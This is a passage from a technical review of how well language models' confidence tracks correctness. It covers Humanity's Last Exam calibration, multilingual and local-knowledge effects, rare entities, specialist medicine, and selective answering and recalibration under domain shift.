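Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so this error is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins. It depends on accuracy as strongly as the ECE does. A model that always stated 100% confidence would have an error of 100 minus its accuracy. The last column of the table shows this value for comparison. The first three rows come from Phan and colleagues, and the others from the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which lists scores as of February 2026.

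| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 80 | 87 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |

Calibration error fell by 39 points from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, while accuracy rose by 43 points. Higher accuracy can account for the whole improvement in calibration, and Gemini's error was only 4 points lower than if it had been certain of every answer. GPT-5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had slightly lower errors than Gemini despite being less accurate, which suggests their confidence was more appropriate.

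The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* shows that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in calibration. Two entries with accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4% have calibration errors of 20 and 51. Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy plus RMS calibration error, so the first model's mean confidence was at most 67%. Among entries with accuracies between 18% and 20.4%, errors range from 34 to 71. The top entry has an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39. Sonnet 5.5, a new entry with an accuracy of 46.1%, has no published calibration error, which makes progress on confidence harder to track than progress on accuracy.

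The way the questions were chosen lowered accuracy and raised calibration error, especially in the earliest results. Contributors first tried each question on several frontier models, and exact-answer questions went forward only if the models failed. A perfectly calibrated model that states 60% confidence on each of 1,000 candidate questions would get about 600 right. If the organizers discard those 600, the model's accuracy on the rest is 0% and its calibration error is 60 percentage points. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that low accuracy is partly by design. The selection should affect newer models less because they were not used in the filtering, though they may still fail on many of the same questions.

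Wrong answer keys make models look more overconfident than they are, just as outdated ones do. According to the Wikipedia article, an investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. If 30% of the answers were wrong, a model that gave the true answer to every question with complete confidence would seem overconfident by 30 percentage points. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a revised exam that it has updated with corrections from the community and outside experts.

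These calibration errors pool all subjects. They show how models behave on questions selected for difficulty, but not whether a model is worse calibrated in, say, classics than in mathematics at the same accuracy. That comparison would require accuracy and mean confidence for each subject.

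## Languages, places and specialist fields that training covers thinly

Answering a translated question takes the same fact as answering the original, but a question about local life may require a fact that the training corpus barely contains in any language. Researchers have to vary the language and the required fact separately to find out which change harms confidence.

Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*, tested twelve models on 2,147 questions in nine languages, including Hungarian, Thai and Arabic. Questions about global facts came from the Wikipedia articles that exist in the most languages, and questions about local facts came from articles that exist in only one language. Each model answered every question in its original language and in English translation, and stated its confidence.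 The table gives averages over the models.

| Questions | Accuracy, original language | ECE, original language | ECE, English translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 73% | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Local facts | 20% | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The type of fact mattered far more than the language, but most of the rise in expected calibration error (ECE) reflects lower accuracy. If all of the error is overconfidence, mean confidence in the original languages fell by about 16 points between global and local facts, while accuracy fell by 52. Confidence therefore fell about 30% as much as accuracy, similar to the ratio for easy and hard questions in English. By this measure, missing local knowledge affects confidence much as any other difficulty does. A topic with an article in only one language is also likely to be obscure, so the comparison doesn't separate local facts from obscure ones.

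### The Marathi study

Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, made a similar comparison in Marathi, the main language of the Indian state of Maharashtra. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated their chance of answering a question correctly, answered it, and then estimated the chance that their answer was right.

The models answered 750 TriviaQA questions in English and in Marathi translation, and 201 new questions that native speakers wrote from Marathi news reports. One of the new questions is which part of the city of Nashik a 2022 court order against tree-felling covered. Kale does not give AUROC for the translated questions.

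| Model and questions | ECE before | AUROC before | ECE after | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, English trivia | 0.195 | 0.567 | 0.194 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, translated trivia | 0.205 | – | 0.189 | – |
| GPT-5.4, local questions | 0.421 | 0.521 | 0.287 | 0.579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English trivia | 0.071 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, translated trivia | 0.122 | – | 0.122 | – |
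| Claude Sonnet 4.6, local questions | 0.378 | 0.558 | 0.255 | 0.616 |

Translation changed expected calibration error (ECE) by at most 0.051, while local questions raised it sharply. Kale does not report accuracy on the local questions, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from lower accuracy. ECE was lower when the models estimated their confidence after answering rather than before. Both estimates refer to the same answers, so the drop must come from a change in confidence. Trying to answer a local question apparently gave the models some evidence that they lacked the fact.

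The evidence that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well on local questions is weaker. GPT-5.4's confidence was already a poor guide to whether its answers were right on English trivia. Its AUROC before answering fell by only 0.046 on local questions, which is less than the margin of error for the English figure alone. Claude's fell by 0.098, which is roughly the margin of error for the difference if about half of its local answers were right.

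The local questions differ from trivia in other ways besides place. They concern recent news, and native speakers graded the answers by hand and gave partial credit. Some may also have several right answers. For example, one asks which city the politician Bachchu Kadu toured in 2023, and he could have toured more than one. Kale therefore warns against attributing the whole gap to locality.

### When language alone matters

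Smaller models lose more when only the language changes. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models from eight families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on human translations of MMLU into 14 languages. It measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer letter. The table shows four of the families.

| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
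|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.046 | 0.231 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Aya | 0.207 | 0.268 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.158 | 0.212 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 | 0.121 | 0.137 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

AUROC was lower outside English in all eight families. Broader training helped calibration more than ranking. From Qwen2.5, whose corpus covers 29 languages, to Qwen3, whose corpus covers 119, the ECE gap between English and other languages shrank from 0.055 to 0.016, but the AUROC gap did not shrink. On a second benchmark, Llama 3's AUROC tended to be higher for languages with a larger share of web pages (rank correlation 0.66). This agrees with earlier studies of low-resource languages summarized in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026).

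A change of language doesn't always cause overconfidence. Aya was overconfident in every language, but Llama 3 was mostly underconfident outside English. Llama 3's expected calibration error (ECE) values need some caution, though. Its ECE in Chinese was 0.419 with an accuracy of only 0.231. Underconfidence can't exceed accuracy, so it can't account for all of that error.

Zhou and colleagues also read confidence from earlier layers by applying the model's output step to them. The last layer was the best calibrated in English, but a somewhat earlier layer was better calibrated in most other languages. They suggest that mostly English training shapes the last layers in a way that harms calibration in other languages.

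#### Confident wording

Languages also have different conventions for expressing doubt. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three models answer 7,494 MMLU questions in five languages and include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt in each answer. GPT-4o used strong wording in 42% of its English answers and 80% of its Mandarin answers. Of those strongly worded answers, 11% were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin, so about 5% of all its English answers and 14% of all its Mandarin answers were both strongly worded and wrong. Its overall accuracy differed by only five points between the two languages.

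In Japanese, where speakers hedge more, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases expressed weak certainty. This hedging protects readers less than it seems to, because bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. All five languages have plenty of training text, so these differences come from conventions of wording rather than thin coverage.

### Rare names, measured in the corpus

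PhantomBench used invented concepts in place of rare ones, but researchers can measure rarity directly when the training corpus is open. In *QuCo-RAG*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted names in the roughly 4 trillion tokens used to pretrain OLMo-2. They then tested the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions that each require several facts.

Two of the compared systems search Wikipedia when the model seems unsure. FLARE searches when a token has low probability, and DRAGIN decides when to search using entropy and the model's attention weights. If these signals tracked missing knowledge, both systems should search more often when names are rare. The table combines the eight published frequency groups into three.

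| Average count of the names in a question | Accuracy without search | Searches per question, FLARE | Searches per question, DRAGIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 12% | 0.90 | 1.29 |
| 51 to 1,000 | 25% | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| Over 1,000 | 25% | 1.29 | 1.27 |

Accuracy was half as high for the rarest names, but FLARE searched less often for them and DRAGIN about equally often. The number of searches measures confidence only indirectly, because a longer answer gives more chances to trigger a search. Name counts worked better as a trigger. A system that searched only when the average count was below 1,000 got 27.6% of questions right with 0.76 searches per question, while FLARE got about 23% right with 1.03.

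*TailNLG* (2026) seems to show the opposite, because models had higher perplexity on rare entities than on well-known ones. But a rare name can be improbable as text without lowering the model's confidence in what it states about that name. FLARE made 2.79 searches per question on biomedical questions, which Min and colleagues attribute to the specialist vocabulary. Token probability thus responds to unusual words, much as classifiers respond to unusual-looking inputs, and unusual words are only a rough guide to missing knowledge.

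Models can also give a more popular name in place of the correct one. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six models about film directors, singers and the birthplaces of basketball players. When ChatGPT answered wrongly, its answer was more popular than the correct one in roughly 40% to 70% of cases. On films and songs, wrong answers also tended to have higher token probabilities when they often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as the subject of the question. This resembles the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues traced inside models.

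Adding these co-occurrence counts to token probability raised AUROC from 0.839 to 0.877, while a correction based on token probability alone raised it only to 0.840. This suggests the counts help identify errors that the model's confidence misses. But the counts come from Wikipedia, and such proxies for training data can be poor. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found a rank correlation of only 0.255 between how often entities appear in Wikidata and in the Dolma training corpus.

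Confidence can also stay flat when accuracy falls. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a Mistral model recommended products that were in Amazon's catalogue 52.1% of the time for users whose target item was popular, and 28.2% of the time for users whose target item was obscure. Its stated confidence was almost the same for both groups. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), models' confidence on multiple-choice questions stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether they picked an obscure or a popular option, while accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.03.

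### Specialist medicine

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence can show when a medical question needs a search. The researchers gave 500 questions from each of three sets to Qwen2.5 32B. The table gives the AUROC for the margin, which is the gap in probability between the top two options.

| Questions | Options | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | AUROC |
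|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 4 | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 3–10 | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist level) | 10 | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

Confidence ranked answers well where search made little difference, and hardly at all where search helped most. On 200 of the specialist questions, they compared five signals:

- the probability of the top option (AUROC 0.394);
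- the margin (0.391);
- the entropy over the options (0.390);
- agreement between five sampled answers and the main one (0.522);
- stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 (0.391).

The published figures are not fully consistent. The margin's AUROC on MedXpertQA is 0.506, 0.45 or 0.391 depending on the table, and none of these values shows a useful ranking. The best accuracy from searching only when the margin is low is 17.5% in one table and 26.0% in another, where the best threshold triggered a search on every question.

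She and colleagues then asked five larger models for their stated confidence on 200 questions from each set.

| Model | Wrong answers, MedQA | AUROC, MedQA | Accuracy, MedXpertQA | AUROC, MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 11 | 0.869 | 57.5% | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 0.842 | 45.0% | 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 26 | 0.815 | 31.0% | 0.532 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 | 0.542 | 41.0% | 0.408 |
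| Kimi-K2.6 | 18 | 0.461 | 30.5% | 0.493 |

On specialist questions, three of the models lost most of their ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The other two could not get much worse, because their stated confidence was already close to useless on the licensing exam.

#### Why losing the ranking is worse than a uniform shift

If a model's confidence is 30 points too high on every specialist question, raising the search threshold by 30 points restores the right decisions about when to search. If confidence doesn't rank right answers above wrong ones, no threshold helps. Searching on half of the MedXpertQA questions would then gain about half of the available 11.2 points, the same as choosing the questions at random. Any correction that keeps the answers in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged. The best correction She and colleagues tried raised AUROC from 0.506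 to 0.507.

The overall level of confidence still matters. If a model gave every MedXpertQA answer a confidence of 0.15, its confidence couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones, but a system with any sensible threshold would search every time and get the full benefit of searching. Systems that search only at low confidence therefore fail when confidence is both too high and uninformative. Some researchers recommend searching by default in any field where nobody has checked the model's confidence.

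#### Could the collapse be an artefact?

The main result, a drop in AUROC from 0.781 to near 0.5, is too large for small samples to explain. With 74 right answers out of 500, the margin of error near 0.5 is about 0.07. But on the subset of 200 it is about 0.11, so values around 0.39 could be due to chance and don't show that higher confidence predicts errors. The larger models' MedQA scores are also imprecise, because some are based on only 8 to 11 wrong answers.

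The answer format explains part of the drop. Suppose that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among ten options. If it knows a share $k$ of the answers, its accuracy is

$$k+\frac{1-k}{10}=0.148,$$

which gives $k\approx0.053$. Lucky guesses then make up 64% of its right answers, and no confidence signal can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Even a signal that perfectly identified the known answers would have an AUROC of only

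$$0.36\times1+0.64\times0.5=0.68.$$

The same calculation gives a ceiling of 0.94 on MedQA. Qwen2.5's drop therefore overstates how much self-knowledge it lost, although 0.506 is still well below 0.68. GLM-5.1 got 45% of the specialist questions right, which gives a ceiling of 0.93. Its AUROC was 0.538, so lucky guesses explain little of its failure. Lucky guesses may also account for some of the lower AUROC that Zhou and colleagues found outside English, where models guessed more.

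Mislabelled questions would have to be very common to have this effect. If a fifth of GLM-5.1's answers on MedXpertQA were right but marked wrong, they would make up 36% of the answers marked wrong and would lower an AUROC of 0.84 to about 0.72, not 0.54.

The type of question is harder to rule out as an explanation. MedXpertQA requires expert reasoning as well as specialist knowledge, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues found errors harder to predict in multi-step reasoning than in recall. A test of simple facts about rare and common diseases, with accuracy matched between the two groups, would show whether thin training coverage alone has the same effect.

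## Abstaining when the questions come from a new domain

Low confidence can trigger a search, as in the medical tests, but it can also be a reason to give no answer at all. In selective answering, a system answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold $\gamma$, and abstains otherwise. Suppose that $m(\gamma)$ of the $n$ answers have a confidence of at least $\gamma$. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

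$$\text{coverage}(\gamma)=\frac{m(\gamma)}{n},\qquad \text{risk}(\gamma)=\frac{1}{m(\gamma)}\sum_{i:\,c_i\ge\gamma}(1-o_i).$$

Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk too. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold. The model from the first worked example gave four answers at 0.9 confidence (three correct), four at 0.7 (two correct) and two at 0.4 (one correct). A threshold of 0.9 gives 40% coverage and 25% risk, 0.7 gives 80% coverage and 37.5% risk, and 0.4 gives 100% coverage and 40% risk. The area under the curve summarizes risk over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better. Another common measure is the highest coverage possible at a fixed accuracy, such as 80%.

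Like AUROC, the curve depends only on the order of the confidences. When questions come from several domains, a model that is overconfident in one can rank its wrong answers there above correct answers from another, even if the order within each domain is perfect. Selective answering therefore requires confidences that are comparable across domains, even if they aren't calibrated.

### BERT on a half-and-half mixture

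Kamath and colleagues finetuned BERT on SQuAD, a dataset in which each question comes with a passage and the answer is a span of that passage. They then tested it on 4,000 new SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five datasets it had never seen: NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The passages in these datasets include news articles and web snippets, and some of the questions require combining several facts. These questions are outside the domain BERT was finetuned on, but because the passages contain the answers, BERT doesn't need to have learned them in pretraining.

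The simplest confidence signal was the softmax probability of BERT's answer. The alternative was a calibrator, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that predicted whether the answer was right. It used seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest softmax probabilities. One version learned only from SQuAD questions that BERT had not trained on. The other learned from equal numbers of SQuAD questions and questions from an outside dataset other than the one used in the test. The results are averages over all 20 ways to pick one of the five outside datasets for the calibrator and another for the test.

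| Confidence signal | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Softmax, with BERT also finetuned on the second outside dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and the second outside dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The last row follows from BERT's accuracy. BERT got 81% of questions right on SQuAD and an average of 39% on the outside datasets, which comes to 60% on the mixture. A perfect ranking would put all the correct answers first, so the system could give those and then add wrong ones until accuracy fell to 80%. Its coverage would be 0.60/0.80, or about 75%.

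The best calibrator gained 7.8 points over softmax at 80% accuracy, but 5.4 of those points came without any outside data, so the second dataset added only 2.4. It helped most when it resembled the test dataset, as with TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets. No other dataset helped much on HotpotQA, which has multi-step questions.

Softmax did so badly that a system answering every SQuAD question and no outside question would have done slightly better, with 50% coverage at 81% accuracy. Such a system would have to recognize questions from an unseen dataset, which is hard. When Kamath and colleagues trained a detector for outside questions on the calibrator's features, its coverage at 80% accuracy was only 37.9%. Even a perfect detector would skip all the outside questions that BERT could answer correctly.

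### Why one threshold fails

BERT's softmax probabilities were lower on questions from outside SQuAD, but not by enough to match its drop in accuracy. At a softmax value of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the outside questions.

Suppose a system answers only when its confidence is above 0.6. It answers 100 outside questions just above that threshold and gets 55 wrong. It abstains on 100 SQuAD questions just below the threshold, although it would have got only 20 wrong. Answering the SQuAD questions instead of the outside ones would prevent 35 errors at the same coverage, but any single threshold low enough to include the SQuAD questions would also include the outside ones.

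The full results show the same problem. With softmax, at the threshold that gave 80% accuracy overall, BERT was right on 92% of the SQuAD questions it answered and 58% of the outside ones. Outside questions made up 38% of the answers but about 78% of the errors. With the better calibrator, BERT answered roughly 650 more SQuAD questions and about 30 fewer outside ones, so the whole gain in coverage came from familiar questions. It was still right on only 60% of the outside questions it answered, so someone who asked only outside questions would have gotten far less accurate answers than the 80% target implies.

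When the test contained only SQuAD questions or only outside questions, softmax confidence did nearly as well as the calibrator. This fits the explanation that confidence fails when used to compare answers from different domains. But it only shows that the calibrator added little within a domain, where both methods could still have ranked answers poorly.

The calibrator may work less well on questions put to an assistant, which usually come without a passage. Removing passage length from its features lowered coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%. Passage length differs greatly between datasets, so it probably helped the calibrator identify the domain.

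Some of the apparent overconfidence also came from strict grading. Kamath and colleagues read 100 of the calibrator's most confident errors on TriviaQA and found that 62% were valid alternative answers or differed from the official answer only in where the span began or ended. On HotpotQA, the share was 34%.

#### Unanswerable questions

Knowing when to abstain in a new domain proved to be a different task from spotting unanswerable questions. Kamath and colleagues retrained BERT on SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions whose passages don't contain an answer, but the calibrator's area under the risk-coverage curve on the mixture barely changed (from 18.5 to 18.4 percentage points). They also used low confidence to label questions as unanswerable. Softmax scored 53.1% on SQuAD 2.0 and the calibrator 54.0%, while giving every question the more common label would have scored 48.9%.

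Unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 look much like ordinary SQuAD questions, but no reader could answer them from the passage. In selective answering, the question usually has an answer, and the system has to predict whether the model will get it wrong. Good results on a benchmark of unanswerable questions, such as the one by Kirichenko and colleagues, therefore don't show that a model will abstain at the right times in an unfamiliar field.

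### Other tasks and methods

Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, compared several methods with softmax confidence in BERT models on 17 datasets, covering question answering, duplicate detection and whether one sentence follows from another. No method consistently beat softmax, and every alternative did worse on adversarial datasets. These results agree with Kamath and colleagues' unmixed tests. They only seem to contradict the 2020 result, because Varshney and colleagues trained their calibrators only on in-domain data and tested each outside dataset separately, so they didn't address the mixture.

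Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, did test mixtures, using models that write text. They finetuned a summarization model on BBC news and gave it articles from other publishers, Reddit stories and chat dialogues. On some CNN articles, it produced the summary "All images are copyrighted". Their baseline signal was perplexity, which they compared with a measure of how far a text lies from the training domain. If $z$ is the average hidden state for the text, the distance is

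$$D(z)=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)-(z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of hidden states in the training domain, and $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance for general web text. A positive value means the text looks more like general web text than like the training data. The table shows how well each signal's ranking of summaries agreed with human ratings, measured by Kendall's $\tau$.

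| Signal | BBC news only | BBC news and three outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Low perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Small distance of the summary from the training domain | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both, by adding their percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Distance was almost useless for picking out the better BBC summaries, but it beat perplexity on the mixture because it could be used to identify datasets on which the model did badly. Passage length may have helped the BERT calibrator in the same way. Perplexity also got worse within an outside domain, with its $\tau$ falling to 0.068 on chat dialogues alone. The finding that raw confidence still works in unmixed tests therefore did not extend to these summaries. Ren and colleagues saw a milder decline in translation.

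The closest replication uses questions about pictures. Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, mixed ordinary questions with questions people had written to defeat existing models. They trained a selector, a small network that predicts from the model's internal representations whether an answer is right. In their own version of the method, ten other models each trained on nine tenths of the data and answered the remaining tenth. They trained the selector on whether those answers were right, so its training labels showed which questions are hard for a model that hasn't trained on them. The table gives their largest model's coverage at 1% risk.

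| Confidence signal | Ordinary questions only | 10% outside questions |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 16.3% | 1.3% |
| Selector trained on the model's own answers | 31.5% | 22.7% |
| Selector trained on other models' answers | 32.9% | 25.4% |

Softmax lost nearly all its coverage when a tenth of the questions were replaced, because a 1% risk limit allows very few confident errors. The selectors kept about three quarters of theirs. This confirms that a trained estimator helps on a mixture, but the other part of the 2020 result did not replicate. When Dancette and colleagues added other outside datasets to a selector's training data, coverage at 1% risk fell slightly, from 19.0% to 18.5% for a smaller model. This may be because questions written to fool a model have little in common with ordinary outside questions.

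Coverage at a fixed accuracy is calculated using the threshold that gives that accuracy on the test set, which nobody can know in advance. Dancette and colleagues therefore also tested the models with thresholds chosen on ordinary questions and a penalty of 100 points for each wrong answer. When two thirds of the test questions came from a new domain, most of the models scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

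### Abstaining when the confidence is unreliable

Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, changed what abstention is for. An ordinary selective system rejects cases in which its prediction is likely to be wrong. Theirs rejects cases in which its stated probability is likely to be wrong. If $f(X)$ is the predicted probability of an outcome $Y$ and $g(X)=1$ means that the system accepts the case, the system is selectively calibrated when

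$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)=\alpha,\ g(X)=1]=\alpha$$

for every probability $\alpha$ that it gives.

If a patient has a 30% risk of lung cancer, the prediction "no cancer" will probably be correct, but a doctor needs to know about the risk. In Fisch and colleagues' tests on scans, rejecting the cases the model was least confident about removed a disproportionate number of the patients who later developed cancer.

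Suppose a model's probabilities are accurate for 80% of cases and 0.2 too low for the rest. The average calibration error is about 0.04. A selector that rejects the second group brings the error to zero at 80% coverage, even though the rejected cases aren't necessarily harder to predict.

To prepare the selector for unknown shifts, Fisch and colleagues distorted the training images in many random ways and trained the selector to keep calibration error low on the distorted sets. For the scans, they instead varied the share that came from each hospital. The selector's inputs included the model's confidence and several measures of how unusual the case was. On new types of distortion and scans from a new hospital, calibration error, summarized over all levels of coverage, was 18% to 25% lower than when selecting by standard signals such as confidence.

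They did not test language models, and the method depends on simulating plausible shifts. Unfamiliar questions are harder to simulate because rewording a question changes its style but leaves the required fact in the model's memory.

### What holds for generative language models

None of the recent studies repeats the half-and-half experiment with a current assistant answering from memory, but several test parts of it.

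A threshold is still necessary, because assistants rarely abstain on their own when a question is clear but its subject is obscure. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on general and niche questions. They answered 98.3% of the clearly specified ones, and 39.1% of those answers were wrong. Most of the few abstentions were on multiple-choice questions with missing options. When the experimenters removed the thing a question referred to, the models asked for clarification 33.7% of the time, so they reacted much more to vague wording than to unfamiliar subjects.

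The best-supported part of the 2020 result is that one threshold doesn't suit a mixture of questions. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, chose thresholds meant to keep risk below 10% for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On science questions like those used to set the threshold, risk exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials. When the proportions of easy and hard questions changed, without any new subject matter, risk exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) could not certify any threshold as safe after pooling questions from two medical benchmarks, because error rates differed between the benchmarks even when all the sampled answers agreed.

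Even within a familiar benchmark, the usefulness of a threshold varies by subject. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, measured stated confidence in 33 models on 1,500 MMLU questions. Average AUROC was 0.750 on applied and professional subjects but 0.655 on formal reasoning. Difficulty doesn't easily explain this, since accuracy was lowest on the applied subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on natural science, so no threshold would have reduced its errors in science. Most other differences between subjects within a single model were too noisy to rely on.

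Cacioli also shows why progress on a familiar benchmark may not help in a new domain. AUROC rose from 0.565 for a Gemma 3 model to 0.771 for a Gemma 4 model, mainly because the newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had confidently got wrong. On the few questions that only the newer model got wrong, its average confidence was still 91%. Claude improved in a more useful way, by becoming less confident in its errors. On questions that both Opus models got wrong, average stated confidence fell from 89% for Opus 4.1 to 81% for Opus 4.5.

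Thresholds sometimes transfer to a new domain. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set them on one collection of long factual answers and found that risk on another roughly matched the targets, although the trade-off between risk and coverage was worse. This is a mild shift, because the two collections test similar skills. A system can also keep adjusting its threshold as feedback arrives. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) reports that this kept risk near its target when questions changed from general knowledge to medicine, but was somewhat less efficient. The method needs feedback from the new domain, which a system doesn't have when the first questions arrive.

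Trained estimators also have an advantage with generative models, at least on familiar data. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), entropy-based signals for Ministral 8B could keep risk below 15% on biomedical questions only by rejecting nearly all of them. Adding a probe trained to predict correctness improved the trade-off between risk and coverage for most combinations of signal and dataset. At 5% risk, the predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained on the records of eight models allowed 30 points more coverage than Llama 3 70B's own token-based confidence. The advantage can disappear when the dataset changes, as it did for the probes of Stacey and colleagues.

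Confidence holds up least well when it has to rank answers within a single new domain. It barely ranked answers to specialist medical questions, even though no familiar questions were mixed in. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) shows that the size of the shift matters for a small Qwen2.5 model that marks names in financial text. On familiar data, 34.3% of all sentences contained an error, but fewer than 2% of the 40% with the highest confidence did. Under a moderate shift, 58.8% of all sentences contained an error, and keeping only a small share with the highest confidence lowered that to between 15% and 25%. Under a severe shift, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no signal found a usefully large set without errors. Low accuracy explains much of that last failure, since even a perfect ranking could have found only the 5% or so of sentences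 that were error-free.

It is still unclear whether training on a different outside dataset helps. The benefit was small in the 2020 experiments and absent in the visual tests. The best supporting evidence from generative models is indirect. P(IK) ranked GSM8K problems better after training on several other tasks than after training on trivia alone.

Training models to abstain without an explicit threshold has also transferred unevenly. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) taught models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to abstain on questions about facts that change over time. It reports that finetuning on examples carried over partly to unrelated benchmarks, while reinforcement learning made the models overconfident on them. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports better transfer from reinforcement learning, with more abstention than a Qwen2.5 3B baseline in most of the domains tested. But its abstention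 scores measure how often a model refuses unanswerable questions, and the SQuAD 2.0 results showed that this is a separate skill from predicting its own errors.

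## Repairing confidence with data from another domain

If a model's answers at 90% confidence are right 75% of the time, the simplest repair is to read its 90% as 75%. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling learn such a translation from graded answers. For a stated confidence $s$, let $\operatorname{logit}(s)=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and let $\sigma$ be the function that turns a logit back into a probability. The two corrections are

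$$g_T(s)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(s)}{T}\right),\qquad g_{a,b}(s)=\sigma\bigl(a\operatorname{logit}(s)+b\bigr).$$

Temperature scaling has one parameter, $T$, and Platt scaling has two, $a$ and $b$. With $T = 2$, temperature scaling takes the square root of the odds, so a confidence of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1).

Suppose that in a new field, the same model's answers at 90% confidence are right only 40% of the time. The corrected value of 0.75 is still 35 points too high. No temperature can fix this, because dividing a positive logit by $T$ never takes the confidence below 0.5. Platt scaling with $a=0.5$ and $b=-1.5$ would fix it, but finding that $b$ requires graded answers from the new field. In a third field, where the model's 90% confidence was already accurate, the original correction would make it underconfident by 15 points.

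Both maps keep answers in the same order (as long as $a$ is positive), so they change calibration but not AUROC. The BERT calibrator could reorder answers because it also used features such as passage length. Fitting a separate map for each domain can also improve the ranking of a mixture by moving answers that are right 75% of the time above those that are right 40% of the time. But the system then needs to know which domain each question comes from.

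### How often a borrowed correction does harm

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, transferred confidence corrections between eight kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and summarization. Language models acting as judges stated the probability that another model's answer was correct. The main test used eight small open judges and every ordered pair of tasks, for a total of 448 transfers. The table shows averages over these transfers, and "harm" is the share in which the correction made the Brier score worse.

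| Correction | Graded answers from the new task | Brier | ECE | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.414 | 0.393 | – |
| Platt, from one other task | 0 | 0.362 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Temperature, from one other task | 0 | 0.267 | 0.281 | 13% |
| Temperature, from all other tasks | 0 | 0.251 | 0.271 | 17% |
| Platt, from the new task | 16 | 0.278 | 0.257 | 12% |
| Temperature, from the new task | 16 | 0.243 | 0.254 | 9% |

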